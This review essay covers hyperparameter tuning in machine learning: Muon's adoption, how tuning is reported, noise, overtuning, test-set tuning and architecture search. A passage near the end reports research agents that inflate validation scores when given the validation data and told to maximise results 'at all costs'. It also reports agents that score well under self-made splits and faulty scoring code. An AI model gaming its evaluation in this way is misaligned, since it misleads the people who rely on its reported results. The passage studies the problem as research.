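The time comparison is weak evidence about large models. Akhtar and colleagues used one processor, a plain reference version of Muon and language models tiny by current standards, and they warn against extending the result to larger models or faster code. Wen and colleagues put the extra computation for matrix methods at under 10% with good engineering. The tuning result may carry over better, since Muon also lost more performance than NAdamW in AlgoPerf when one configuration had to be used for all workloads.

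### How Muon displaced a default

The history of training algorithms gives evidence for both views of diversity. Variety was high, with more than a hundred published algorithms, but balance was poor, because the 15 that Schmidt and colleagues tested accounted for over 96% of the mentions in titles and abstracts in 2020. Dahl and colleagues described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which people assume that an algorithm is not useful unless it is already widely adopted. AdamW's head start in tuning indirectly made matters worse. Inventors could always beat the old published recipe, so claims of a twofold gain became common, and practitioners had good reason to ignore them.

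Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, and it broke the pattern within about two years. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the notable case of a real training run that used a new algorithm, a variant of Muon. Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that DeepSeek also used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4. Smaller groups have followed. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of open language models for Portuguese, compares AdamW with a combination of AdamW and Muon over 12,000 training steps. The combination gave steadier training and a better final score, and the team adopted it because of this test and "anecdotal evidence from large-scale deployments".

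These adoptions seem to conflict with the benchmark that tuned AdamW most thoroughly. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, and the curves predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion weights. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are far larger than that. The prediction extrapolates a long way from a few runs, and Akhtar and colleagues cite large-scale studies that found Muon efficient, so I would trust the large runs more. But a company's decision to use an algorithm is not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how much better or worse a fully tuned AdamW would have done.

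With equal tuning, AdamW's close relatives, which treat each weight separately, lost most of their claimed advantage. Wen and colleagues found them on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Algorithms that treat weights as matrices kept a clear lead on all but the largest of their models, and these algorithms add the most diversity by Stirling's measure of distance.

Researchers have since begun to concentrate on Muon. The reference list of *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) includes AdaMuon, NorMuon, MuonEq, Muown and Mousse, all variations on Muon from a single year. The standard version of Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, so AdamW is still used for the rest, including the table that turns words into numbers. In the two small language models that Akhtar and colleagues trained with Muon, AdamW still updated 73% and 58% of the weights.

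## How much tuning researchers do and how much of it they report

The researchers who retuned recommenders and training algorithms often ran dozens of trials per method because they were checking earlier results. Most papers have a different aim and a smaller budget. The evidence on ordinary practice comes from surveys of authors and from reviews that count what papers disclose. Both suggest that manual tuning is still common and that readers often can't tell how much researchers did.

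### What authors say they did

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. About 36% of the NeurIPS researchers and 49% of the ICLR researchers replied. The vast majority of respondents whose papers contained experiments had tuned hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. Most of the others had used grid search. Respondents typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models during tuning.

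A grid of fewer than 50 models is coarse. Trying three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 models, but adding a fourth hyperparameter raises that to 81. With five hyperparameters, a grid of under 50 models has room for only two values of each, which takes 32. The learning rate mattered on every data set that Bergstra and Bengio tested, and two values of it could easily both miss the good range.

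Most authors also said they had tuned their baselines, and they typically had about four. This is hard to reconcile with other studies, which repeatedly found poorly tuned baselines. One explanation is that "tuning" covers very different amounts of work, so an author who tried three learning rates on a baseline could honestly answer yes. Authors who had neglected their baselines may also have been less likely to reply.

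*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and data set in policy learning, in which a model learns how to act, for example how to move a robot's joints. On tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, the ranking was close to final within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. The paper recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Stopping there may give a nearly optimal score for each method but still leave the methods in the wrong order.

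Practitioners outside the big conferences also tune by hand. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 people from universities and companies and then surveyed 71. More participants had used manual tuning than any other method, followed by Bayesian optimisation, grid search and random search. Most had used at least three methods, so they had alternatives to manual tuning.

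Bayesian optimisation ranked high in Hasebrook and colleagues' survey, but grid search was the main automatic method in Bouthillier and Varoquaux's conference survey. Hasebrook and colleagues asked which methods people had ever used, whereas Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked about particular papers. Hasebrook and colleagues also recruited by email and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject, and only 31 participants completed the whole questionnaire.

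### Why people still tune by hand

Many people tune by hand to understand their model. They guess what a change will do, make it, and see at once whether they were right. In a survey by Hasebrook and colleagues, 69% of respondents had tuned partly for this reason, and they rated manual tuning as very helpful for it. One interviewee, who had altered a standard architecture and didn't know what would go wrong, found mistakes easier to spot by watching each run.

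Other researchers believe they can find good settings in fewer runs than a program can. Three of the scientists interviewed tuned by hand when compute was scarce because they thought they could predict the effect of each change. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning beats more advanced methods, and they cite several cases in which it did worse. Most survey participants who had tuned by hand to save computation felt that they had not saved any.

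Setting up a search tool also takes work. One interviewee complained about the extra code needed to wrap a model in a search method and run it on a cluster, and another would reject even an excellent optimiser that lacked an online dashboard for managing runs. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* describes a survey at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, where researchers gave similar reasons for not using search tools: they found them too complicated, thought they could do better by hand, and lacked the compute. Mila was promoting its own search tool, but it concedes that manual tuning is efficient for small budgets, because a person can reuse what they learned from similar models, while most search programs start without that knowledge.

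Some researchers choose a tuning method for social reasons. Two academics chose grid search over Bayesian optimisation because their readers knew it, and a less familiar method would have needed an explanation that had little to do with the paper. Another tuned by hand because their research community didn't value extensive searches, and one did so to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared machines.

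Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Call to Action for a Human-Centered AutoML Paradigm*, partly blame the tools. Most return only the best-scoring design, but people often discover what they want from a model only while building it. Researchers also want to know how sensitive a method is to its hyperparameters. Records of a finished search could help show this, but a search that concentrates on promising configurations collects little data about the rest, so sensitivity estimates based on those records are biased.

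### What papers leave out

Reviews of published papers cover narrower fields than the conference survey, but they don't depend on authors' memories. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of environmental research. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (Gong and Chen, 2024) reviews studies that use neural networks to predict how well software will perform with given settings. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of papers from one track of a conference on algorithms that improve solutions by mutation and selection. *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models* covers political science, and *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) covers research on Bayesian optimisation.

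| Field | Papers reviewed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental research | Over 140, all highly cited | 19.6% used a formal search such as grid search; 25.7% used trial and error |
| Predicting software performance | 99 | 63 tuned by hand |
| Evolutionary computation | 168, from 2016 to 2025 | 25 used automated tuning; 62 supplied any code, data or other extra material |
| Political science | 64, from 2016 to 2021 | 36 gave no hyperparameter values; 49 did not explain how they tuned |
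| Bayesian optimisation across several tasks | 40 | 12 fully reported the number of trials relative to the number of options |

More than half of the environmental papers fall into neither category. Either the researchers didn't tune or they didn't mention it, and readers can't tell which.

The figure of 25 for evolutionary computation is a high estimate, because Da Ros and colleagues counted a paper as automated if a program set at least some of its parameters. Search ranges were among the details that authors reported least reliably. Many papers gave only phrases such as "default settings", which don't identify the values. Only three of the 168 papers contained enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors. Papers that won a best-paper award were no more complete than the others, though they supplied extra material twice as often.

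Even in research on tuning itself, none of the 40 papers on Bayesian optimisation compared the same methods at several trial budgets, so readers can't tell from them whether the ranking would change with more or fewer trials.

None of these samples represents deep learning as a whole, and political scientists or hydrologists may have less reason than machine learning researchers to care about tuning. But the same pattern appeared closer to the centre of the field, where most papers on LoRA variants used a fixed learning rate.

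### What a full report contains

To judge or repeat a search, a reader needs to know the range of values for each hyperparameter, the method used to choose among them, the number of trials, the rule for picking the winner, and the hardware and time used. Jesse Dodge and colleagues recommended reporting these in the 2019 paper *Show Your Work*, along with the curve of expected best score against number of trials. The sentence "we tuned the hyperparameters on the validation set" omits almost all of this. A sufficient description might be that the researchers drew 60 random configurations, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 on a logarithmic scale and dropout between 0 and 0.5, trained each for 20 passes through the training data, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and did the same for all three baselines, using 300 hours on one graphics processor.

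The information needed to repeat a hyperparameter search depends on the search method. According to Hasebrook and colleagues, anyone can repeat a grid search from the list of values. Repeating a random search also requires the random number generator and its seed, and Bayesian optimisation also requires the surrogate model, its own hyperparameters and the acquisition function. With manual tuning, a researcher can publish every value they tried but not the reasons for trying each one.

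In December 2025, COSEAL, an international network of researchers who study how to choose and configure algorithms, published *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines advise researchers to give every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget, and to justify any difference in how they tune them. They say the search space should include the existing default values and be wide enough to contain the best ones. They suggest comparing a new search method with random search given two, four or ten times the resources, to show whether the new method is better than random search with more computing power. They also mention counting the resources used for tuning as part of a method's total, but note that few people do so.

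Some benchmarks turn this kind of advice into rules. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for geospatial models, allows at most 16 trials per data set. Entrants must choose the best configuration on the validation set, retrain it five times and evaluate all five versions on the test set. They must also document their search spaces, and organisers may flag an entry as over-engineered if it uses a search space tailored to each data set.

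Sixteen random trials have only a 56% chance of including a setting from the best 5% of a search space, by the same formula that gives 95% for 60 trials. A low limit like this keeps the contest affordable for small groups, but it favours methods that are easy to tune and researchers who already know which values to try. The benchmark's own baseline experiments tuned only the learning rate and batch size, over the same fixed space for every model. This treats all models alike, but a value that suits one method can handicap another, as the embedding sizes in recommender research showed.

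### Whether checklists have changed reporting

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme, described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). It included a policy on submitting code, a community challenge to reproduce published results, and a checklist that authors fill in when they submit a paper. Other conferences have since adopted similar checklists.

One question on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results, even if the authors release their code. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) answers yes and points to the sections with the details. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) includes the completed checklist for the 2026 conference on automated machine learning, which is more specific. Its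 questions include whether the authors used the same evaluation protocol for every method and whether they specified search spaces and tuning details. Authors fill in both checklists themselves, so a yes does not show that they were careful, and none of these questions covers the number of trials.

There is little direct evidence on whether checklists changed how researchers report tuning. Da Ros and colleagues scored each of their 168 papers by the share of applicable details it included. The median was 0.57 around 2020 and 0.66 in 2024, but scores varied so much within each year that the differences between years were not statistically significant. Their papers came from one track of one conference, and they did not test the effect of any particular checklist. They also cite an older review of 400 papers from two general AI conferences, none of which was fully reproducible, although practice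 improved modestly over time. In recommender systems, the share of papers with usable code was about the same in 2025 as in 2019. These results show no sign of a large improvement, but counting the tuning details in NeurIPS papers from before and after 2019 would be a much better test.

Such counts may soon take far less work. Da Ros and colleagues also had a small language model fill in their checklist from each paper's text and code, and on average it matched the human assessment on about 77% of the items. They propose using it to flag papers for human review, since it sometimes confuses a missing detail with one that doesn't apply.

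### Tuning a model that is too large to search

Lindauer and colleagues point out that researchers who train the largest model their hardware allows cannot run it many times. Running 20 full-size trials would take 20 times the compute of a single run. Developers instead tune small models and then work out the settings for the full-size one.

Maximal update parameterization does this with a theoretical rule that rescales the best settings of a narrow network to suit a wider one. In Greg Yang and colleagues' demonstration, the search used about 7% as much compute as the final training run. Researchers can test the rule before relying on it by repeating a small search at two or three widths and checking that the best setting, after rescaling, stays the same.

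The rule deals with width. The best settings can also change with the amount of training data and the batch size, and Wen and colleagues found that weight decay needed retuning as well. An alternative is to measure the change and extrapolate it, usually with a power law. If η is the best learning rate for a model with N weights, the law is

η = a Nᵇ, or equivalently log η = log a + b log N.

This is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a few small searches are enough to estimate a and b. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.008 at 100 million weights and 0.004 at 400 million. Quadrupling the size halves the rate, so b is −0.5, and the predicted rate for 6.4 billion weights is 0.001. If every run trains on the same amount of text, one run at the largest size takes roughly as much computation as 64 at the smallest.

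A small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the predicted learning rate the further one extrapolates. If the true value of b in this example were −0.4, the best rate at 6.4 billion weights would be about 0.0013, a third higher than predicted, and at 102 billion weights it would be 74% higher. An error of that size can matter, since SOAP lost its lead over a rival algorithm at twice its best learning rate. Wen and colleagues confirmed their extrapolation with a full search, but it reached only a little more than twice the size of their largest fitted model. Developers who extrapolate to a model a hundred times larger generally can't run that check, because they extrapolate when they can't search at full size.

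Hyperparameter settings that work well on small models may also work well on large ones, even when the ranking of methods changes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the lead that the best new training algorithms had over AdamW shrank as the models grew. A team that chooses a method on small models may therefore choose the wrong one, even if it tunes that method well at full size.

### What an outsider can check

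With the code, the data and a full description, an outsider can rerun a search on a small model and see whether it finds a configuration of similar quality. Publishing the score of every trial makes checking much easier, because readers can then calculate the expected best score for any smaller budget and see whether the best value of a hyperparameter lies at the edge of the range searched. If the best learning rate was the highest one tried, the researchers should probably have tried higher ones. Outsiders can also tune the baselines, as the retuning studies did.

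Researchers can't always reproduce the same numbers, even from a complete description. In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match pathology images with text and had trouble reproducing results even after following the usual documentation advice. Graphics processors round numbers differently when they run calculations in parallel, and changing the software version can also alter the results. Other researchers therefore have to compare the averages and spreads of several runs instead of single scores.

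The number of trials that a team ran is much harder to verify. Take the earlier example of a method whose scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 1. If a paper reports a search of 20 trials, readers will expect a best score of about 91.9. If the team had run 100 and published only the batch of 20 that contained the winner, the expected best score would be 92.5, and the published log would look normal. The extra runs need not be dishonest. Researchers often try a method informally before the official search begins, and use what they learn to set the ranges. Choi and colleagues admitted to doing this, and most papers don't mention it.

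For the largest models, outsiders can rarely check more than the small-scale part of the argument. They can test whether a scaling rule holds on models they can afford to train, but they can't repeat the final run or find out how much better another configuration would have done. The developers usually don't know that either, because they trained the full-size model with only one or a few configurations.

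## How far a score chosen by search can be trusted

Even a fully documented search can produce a misleading score. The score contains *noise*, because a different random seed or a different division of the data would have given a different number. The search may also have suffered from *overtuning*, replacing a good configuration with one that does better on the validation set but worse on new data. Researchers also sometimes practise *test-set tuning*, choosing a configuration using the same labels they use to report its score.

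Noise can push a score up or down. Overtuning leaves the researcher with a worse model, though an untouched test set will still measure it fairly. Tuning on the test set may not make the model worse, but its reported score will be too high on average.

### Where the noise comes from

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the noise in five tasks, including classifying small photographs, judging the sentiment of sentences and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule. They changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. To measure how much noise the search itself adds, they also ran each of three search methods 20 times, with 200 trials per search.

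The choice of training and test examples caused the most variation. The starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search made, on average, as much difference as changing the starting weights.

The size of the test set explains most of the variation from the data. If a model gets a share p of n test examples right, and its errors are independent, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

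√(p(1 − p) / n).

The binomial formula gives the standard error of a measured accuracy on a finite test set. At 90% accuracy, it is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. The formula closely matched what Bouthillier and colleagues saw in their three classification tasks. The total noise was of the same order as the improvements that researchers had published on such benchmarks.

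The usual precaution, which GEO-Bench-2 requires, is to retrain the winning configuration a few times and average the scores. This helps less than one might expect, because runs that share a search and a data split also share their luck. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV.

Extra runs shrink V/k towards zero, but the variance of the average never falls below ρV. With ρ at 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the average of two independent runs. In the experiments, changing only the starting weights was at best as good as two full repeats, however many runs the researchers added. Changing everything except the hyperparameters was as good as between two and 100 full repeats, depending on the task. A full repeat includes a new hyperparameter search, and 100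 of them took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that reused one search.

### How often one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by the *probability of outperforming*, written P(A > B). The researcher runs A and B in pairs, using the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds within each pair. The share of pairs in which A scores higher is the estimate of P(A > B). Resampling the pairs with replacement many times, and recalculating the share each time, gives a confidence interval.

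A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. If A wins 21 of 29 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.86, so A passes. If A wins 17, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.76, and luck could explain the result. The upper-end requirement is lenient, since meeting it only means the runs have not ruled out a probability of 0.75.

If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation and independent runs, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. To keep both false alarms and misses at 5%, the number of pairs must be at least

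N = ((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 (γ − 0.5)))²,

where γ is the probability that the researcher wants to detect. This gives 29 pairs for γ = 0.75 and about 720 for γ = 0.55, so a small advantage is very expensive to establish.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated three ways of declaring a winner, using the variances they had measured.

| Rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
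| Average 50 runs and require a lead as large as a typical published improvement | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The averaging rule misses so much because a typical published improvement was about two standard deviations, and many real improvements are smaller.

The recommended test compares two methods. Comparing more requires a stricter threshold, and Bouthillier and colleagues accept that choosing the best of hundreds of methods is partly arbitrary. The number of training runs is the larger obstacle. Most authors in the conference survey had trained fewer than 50 models during tuning, so 29 pairs of final runs would have more than doubled their work. A laboratory that trains a large language model only once cannot use the test.

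### When the search picks a worse model

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give overtuning an exact definition. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the configurations in the order that the search tries them. After t trials, the leader λ*ₜ is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Write test(λ) for the error of a configuration's model on new data. Then

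overtuning after t trials = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), over all s ≤ t.

This is how much worse the current leader is than the best leader so far. Suppose a search runs three trials and each one becomes the new leader.

| Trial | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default settings) | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 11.3% |

The overtuning is 11.3 − 11.0 = 0.3 points. *Relative overtuning* divides this by the search's largest gain over its first configuration, here 12.5 − 11.0 = 1.5 points. The result is 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of that gain. If the third configuration had an error of 12.8% on new data, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the researcher would have done better to keep the default. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe.

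A validation score can be too good without overtuning. After the second trial, the leading model's validation error was half a point too low, but the search had still picked the better model.

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven published collections of hyperparameter searches, which had used random search or a fixed grid. They left out the 38.5% of searches that had gained less than 0.001 over the first configuration, on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless ratios. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. Around 10% ended with a worse configuration than they began with, and some of the excluded searches may have done so too.

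Three of the collections showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues studied one of those two in detail, a collection of 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on data sets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples.

The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. The odds rose during the search but levelled off in the later trials.

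The most reliable remedy was *cross-validation*, which divides the data into five parts and trains five times, each time scoring the model on a different part. Repeating this five times with new divisions cut the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. However, this takes 25 training runs per configuration, which is practical for small models but not for most deep learning.

Remedies that need less computation gave mixed results. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but about a quarter less severely. Stopping the search early helped only a little. Drawing a new validation split for every trial slightly increased overtuning overall, but reduced it when researchers used a single validation set per trial and scored models by AUC. Setting aside extra data to choose the final configuration can make the result worse, because it leaves less data for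 the search.

Longer automated searches don't necessarily make validation scores less reliable. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 trials for every search method, with only small gaps between the two.

### Tuning every method on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known code that tunes on the test set, a practice textbooks forbid. One reason is that benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers use the validation labels for both tuning and final testing. The official PyTorch example for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, checks the network on the validation set after every pass through the data and keeps the best version. The code for three well-known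 image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test" in its output. The code for the language model RoBERTa keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the split used for its reported score. BERT's developers also chose among configurations and random restarts by their scores on a benchmark's development set.

Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when everybody does this. They used five tasks: MNIST-1D, a simplified form of handwritten digit recognition; CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes; and the language tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They used eight networks per task and ran 30 searches of 30 random trials for each of the 40 pairs of network and task, training 36,000 models in total.

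Every search began with a new split into training, validation and test data. The researchers trained 30 models and then picked two winners from them, one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. If A(λ, D) is the accuracy of configuration λ on data D, the inflation is

Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test),

where λ_test and λ_val are the two winners. Both come from the same 30 models, so Δ measures only the effect of choosing on the test set. It can't be negative, because λ_test has the highest test accuracy by definition. It is zero when both rules pick the same model, which happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches.

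Inflation appeared after only three trials on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, and after about 15 on CIFAR-10. However, the criterion was easy to meet. Fregonara and colleagues tested whether the test-tuned winner came out ahead more than half the time, counting ties as half a win. The test-tuned winner can never come out behind, so it meets the criterion once the two selection rules disagree often enough.

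The table shows the size of the inflation in percentage points, averaged over the eight networks in each task. The last two columns give the number of networks that moved up the ranking.

| Task | Test examples | Inflation | Standard deviation between runs | Moved up when only that network was test-tuned | Moved up when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3 | 0 |
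| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4 | 1 |

The average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 pairs. In the worst case, the small language model DistilBERT on RTE, the average inflation was 1.25 times the standard deviation.

Tuning all the networks on the test set instead of the validation set hardly changed their rankings. The rankings were identical on three tasks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places, and those pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. The best network stayed the same on every task. These rankings use averages over 30 searches. Rankings from single searches were less stable, but test-set tuning still reordered only about two of the 28 possible pairs, while repeating the validation-tuned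 experiment with a new split reordered nearly five.

The rankings held because test-set tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts. On most tasks it helped weaker networks slightly more, which narrowed the gaps. On RTE, the best network gained 1.26 points and the worst 2.81, reducing the gap between them from 14.6 points to 13.0.

Fregonara and colleagues also evaluated the winning CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar photographs. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% accuracy and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the advantage of tuning on the test set had disappeared.

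### Where the reassurance stops

The finding holds only if every method gets the same treatment. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network at a time on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. They also cite *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (2026), in which Ihor Koleiev and colleagues studied a set of leaderboards for predicting how the body handles a drug. Koleiev and colleagues deliberately tuned a model on the test set and got it into the top ranks. They also examined the top three entries on every leaderboard in the set, and several had serious problems with reproducibility, leaked test data or inflated scores.

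Treating networks equally also means giving them equal search budgets. Fregonara and colleagues gave every network 30 trials, but the number varies widely across published papers. By the formula for the expected best of n trials, a team that tries 100 configurations on a shared test set can expect its best score to be about one standard deviation higher than that of a team that tries ten, even if every configuration is equally good.

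Comparing the inflation with noise also makes it look less serious than it is, because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not inflation. On MNIST-1D, the average over 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, but the inflation is still 1.13 points.

The searches covered only four or five settings, including the random seed. A larger test of one network, with 100 trials and 10,000 test examples, found that inflation stayed small compared with the noise. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that learn from earlier trials could produce larger gaps than random search, which does not use earlier scores to choose new settings.

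Other evidence suggests that repeated use of a test set may cause little overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2018 and 2019. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in more than 100 online machine learning competitions.

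### Hundreds of code changes against one score

A research agent, unlike random search, reacts to every score it sees. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound to show why this matters. Suppose that a search can return only one of M models, all fixed before anybody looks at the n held-out examples. With probability 1 − δ, every model's measured accuracy is then within

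√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. With δ = 0.05 and the 11,040 test images of the CIFAR-10 experiment, this limit is 1.8 points for 30 models and only 2.2 for 1,000. With the 509 examples of RTE, it is 8.3 points for 30 models. The number of trials therefore matters much less than the amount of held-out data, as long as the search does not react to the scores.

If the search does react to the scores, M must also count every model it would have produced had they been different, which can make M enormous. Bertran and colleagues kept it small by telling an agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With 50 attempts and 5,000 validation examples, the limit was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

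Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted little, even when they saw the full score. On eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts each, validation and hidden test results stayed close together. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good training recipes consist of familiar choices that take few words to describe. The agents did overfit when they had access to the validation examples themselves and were told to maximise the score "at all costs". In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden test result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

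Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, but Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave agents only 65 forecast dates. In three searches of about 200 experiments each, the agents looked for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of growth in the euro area. During the search, the three winning methods had errors 0.86, 0.51 and 0.81 times that of a simple average. On 36 later quarters, the ratios were 0.95, 0.81 and 1.09, so all three did less well than in the search and the third did worse than the average. The pandemic accounts for some of the change, but the third method was still worse than the average with 2020 left out.

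The way the agent gets its score matters too. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on past machine learning competitions. When the agents scored their own work on splits they had made themselves, they beat about 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and did no better after 72 hours. With fixed, hidden scoring, they improved from 72% to 76% over the same period. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement under self-scoring more to lucky splits and faulty scoring code than to memorised data, because choosing the final solution on data that the search had never used made little difference.

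### Which claims about a ranking survive

With hyperparameters tuned on the test set, RoBERTa scored 74.9% on RTE, DeBERTa 74.7%, XLNet 70.5% and DistilBERT 61.9%.

With validation tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy was 73.6%, so the claim that it is 74.9% accurate does not hold. Its lead over DeBERTa under the same tuning was 0.5 points, but each model's standard deviation was nearly two points. The lead is therefore not established, and confirming it would take about 260 paired runs.

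The claim that RoBERTa and DeBERTa are better than XLNet holds even if only XLNet is tuned on the test set, because its score of 70.5% is still below the 73.1% that DeBERTa reached with validation tuning. DistilBERT's last place holds for the same reason.

When a table mixes scores tuned on test data with scores tuned on validation data, a lead can be trusted only if it is clearly larger than both the noise and the likely inflation from tuning. Judging a smaller lead requires knowing how many trials were behind each score and which data was used to choose it, and many papers leave this out.

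## Architecture search in a space fixed by people

Most of the searches described so far tuned models that people had already designed. Architecture search also chooses the structure of the network, so if automation widens the range of models, this is where some of the best evidence should be. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) call its results "fairly prosaic" in *einspace*. Researchers have released more than 1,000 papers on the subject since 2020, but networks designed by people still dominate, and search played no part in the field's shift from convolutional networks to transformers. Ericsson and colleagues partly blame the search spaces, which often contained nothing like a transformer. If they are right, classical architecture search mostly picked the best member of a family of networks that people had already defined.

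### A repeated cell

Hand-designed image networks often repeat one block of layers many times. In 2018, Barret Zoph and colleagues used this idea to make search easier. Their program designed only a small block, or *cell*, and the researchers decided in advance how to stack copies of it. The best-known search space of this kind comes from DARTS, a 2019 search method.

A DARTS network has two kinds of cell, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves its height and width. Each cell has two inputs and four steps. At each step, the search picks two of the results available so far and an operation to apply to each. It chooses from seven operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (which replaces a patch of values with its average or maximum), and passing the values on unchanged.

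The first step has two results to choose from, which allows one pair. The second has three results, which allows three pairs. The third step allows six pairs and the fourth allows ten, so there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to wire a cell. With seven possible operations for each of the eight connections, there are 180 × 7⁸, or about a billion, possible cells. Choosing one cell of each kind gives about 10¹⁸ possible networks.

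All of these networks are convolutional and share the same overall layout, because people chose the operations and how the cells are stacked. Repeating one cell also rules out networks whose parts differ, and *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025) describes this as a handicap in finding novel designs. According to *Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), researchers who search for image generators still seem to favour cells, probably because they keep the search space small.

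### What a search costs

Zoph and Le's original method trained every candidate network separately. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* reports that finding one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, took 800 graphics processors 28 days, or 22,400 processor-days. Searching for a cell instead of a whole network reduced this to about 2,000 processor-days, which was still too much for most university groups.

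*Weight sharing*, introduced in 2018 by a method called ENAS, saved the most computation. The program builds one big network that contains every candidate, so candidates with the same operation in the same place share its weights. Each training step updates only the weights that one chosen candidate uses. The program can then score thousands of candidates with the shared weights, and it trains only the best one from scratch. DARTS also shares weights, but it gives each operation a numerical strength, adjusts the strengths by gradient descent, and keeps the strongest operations.

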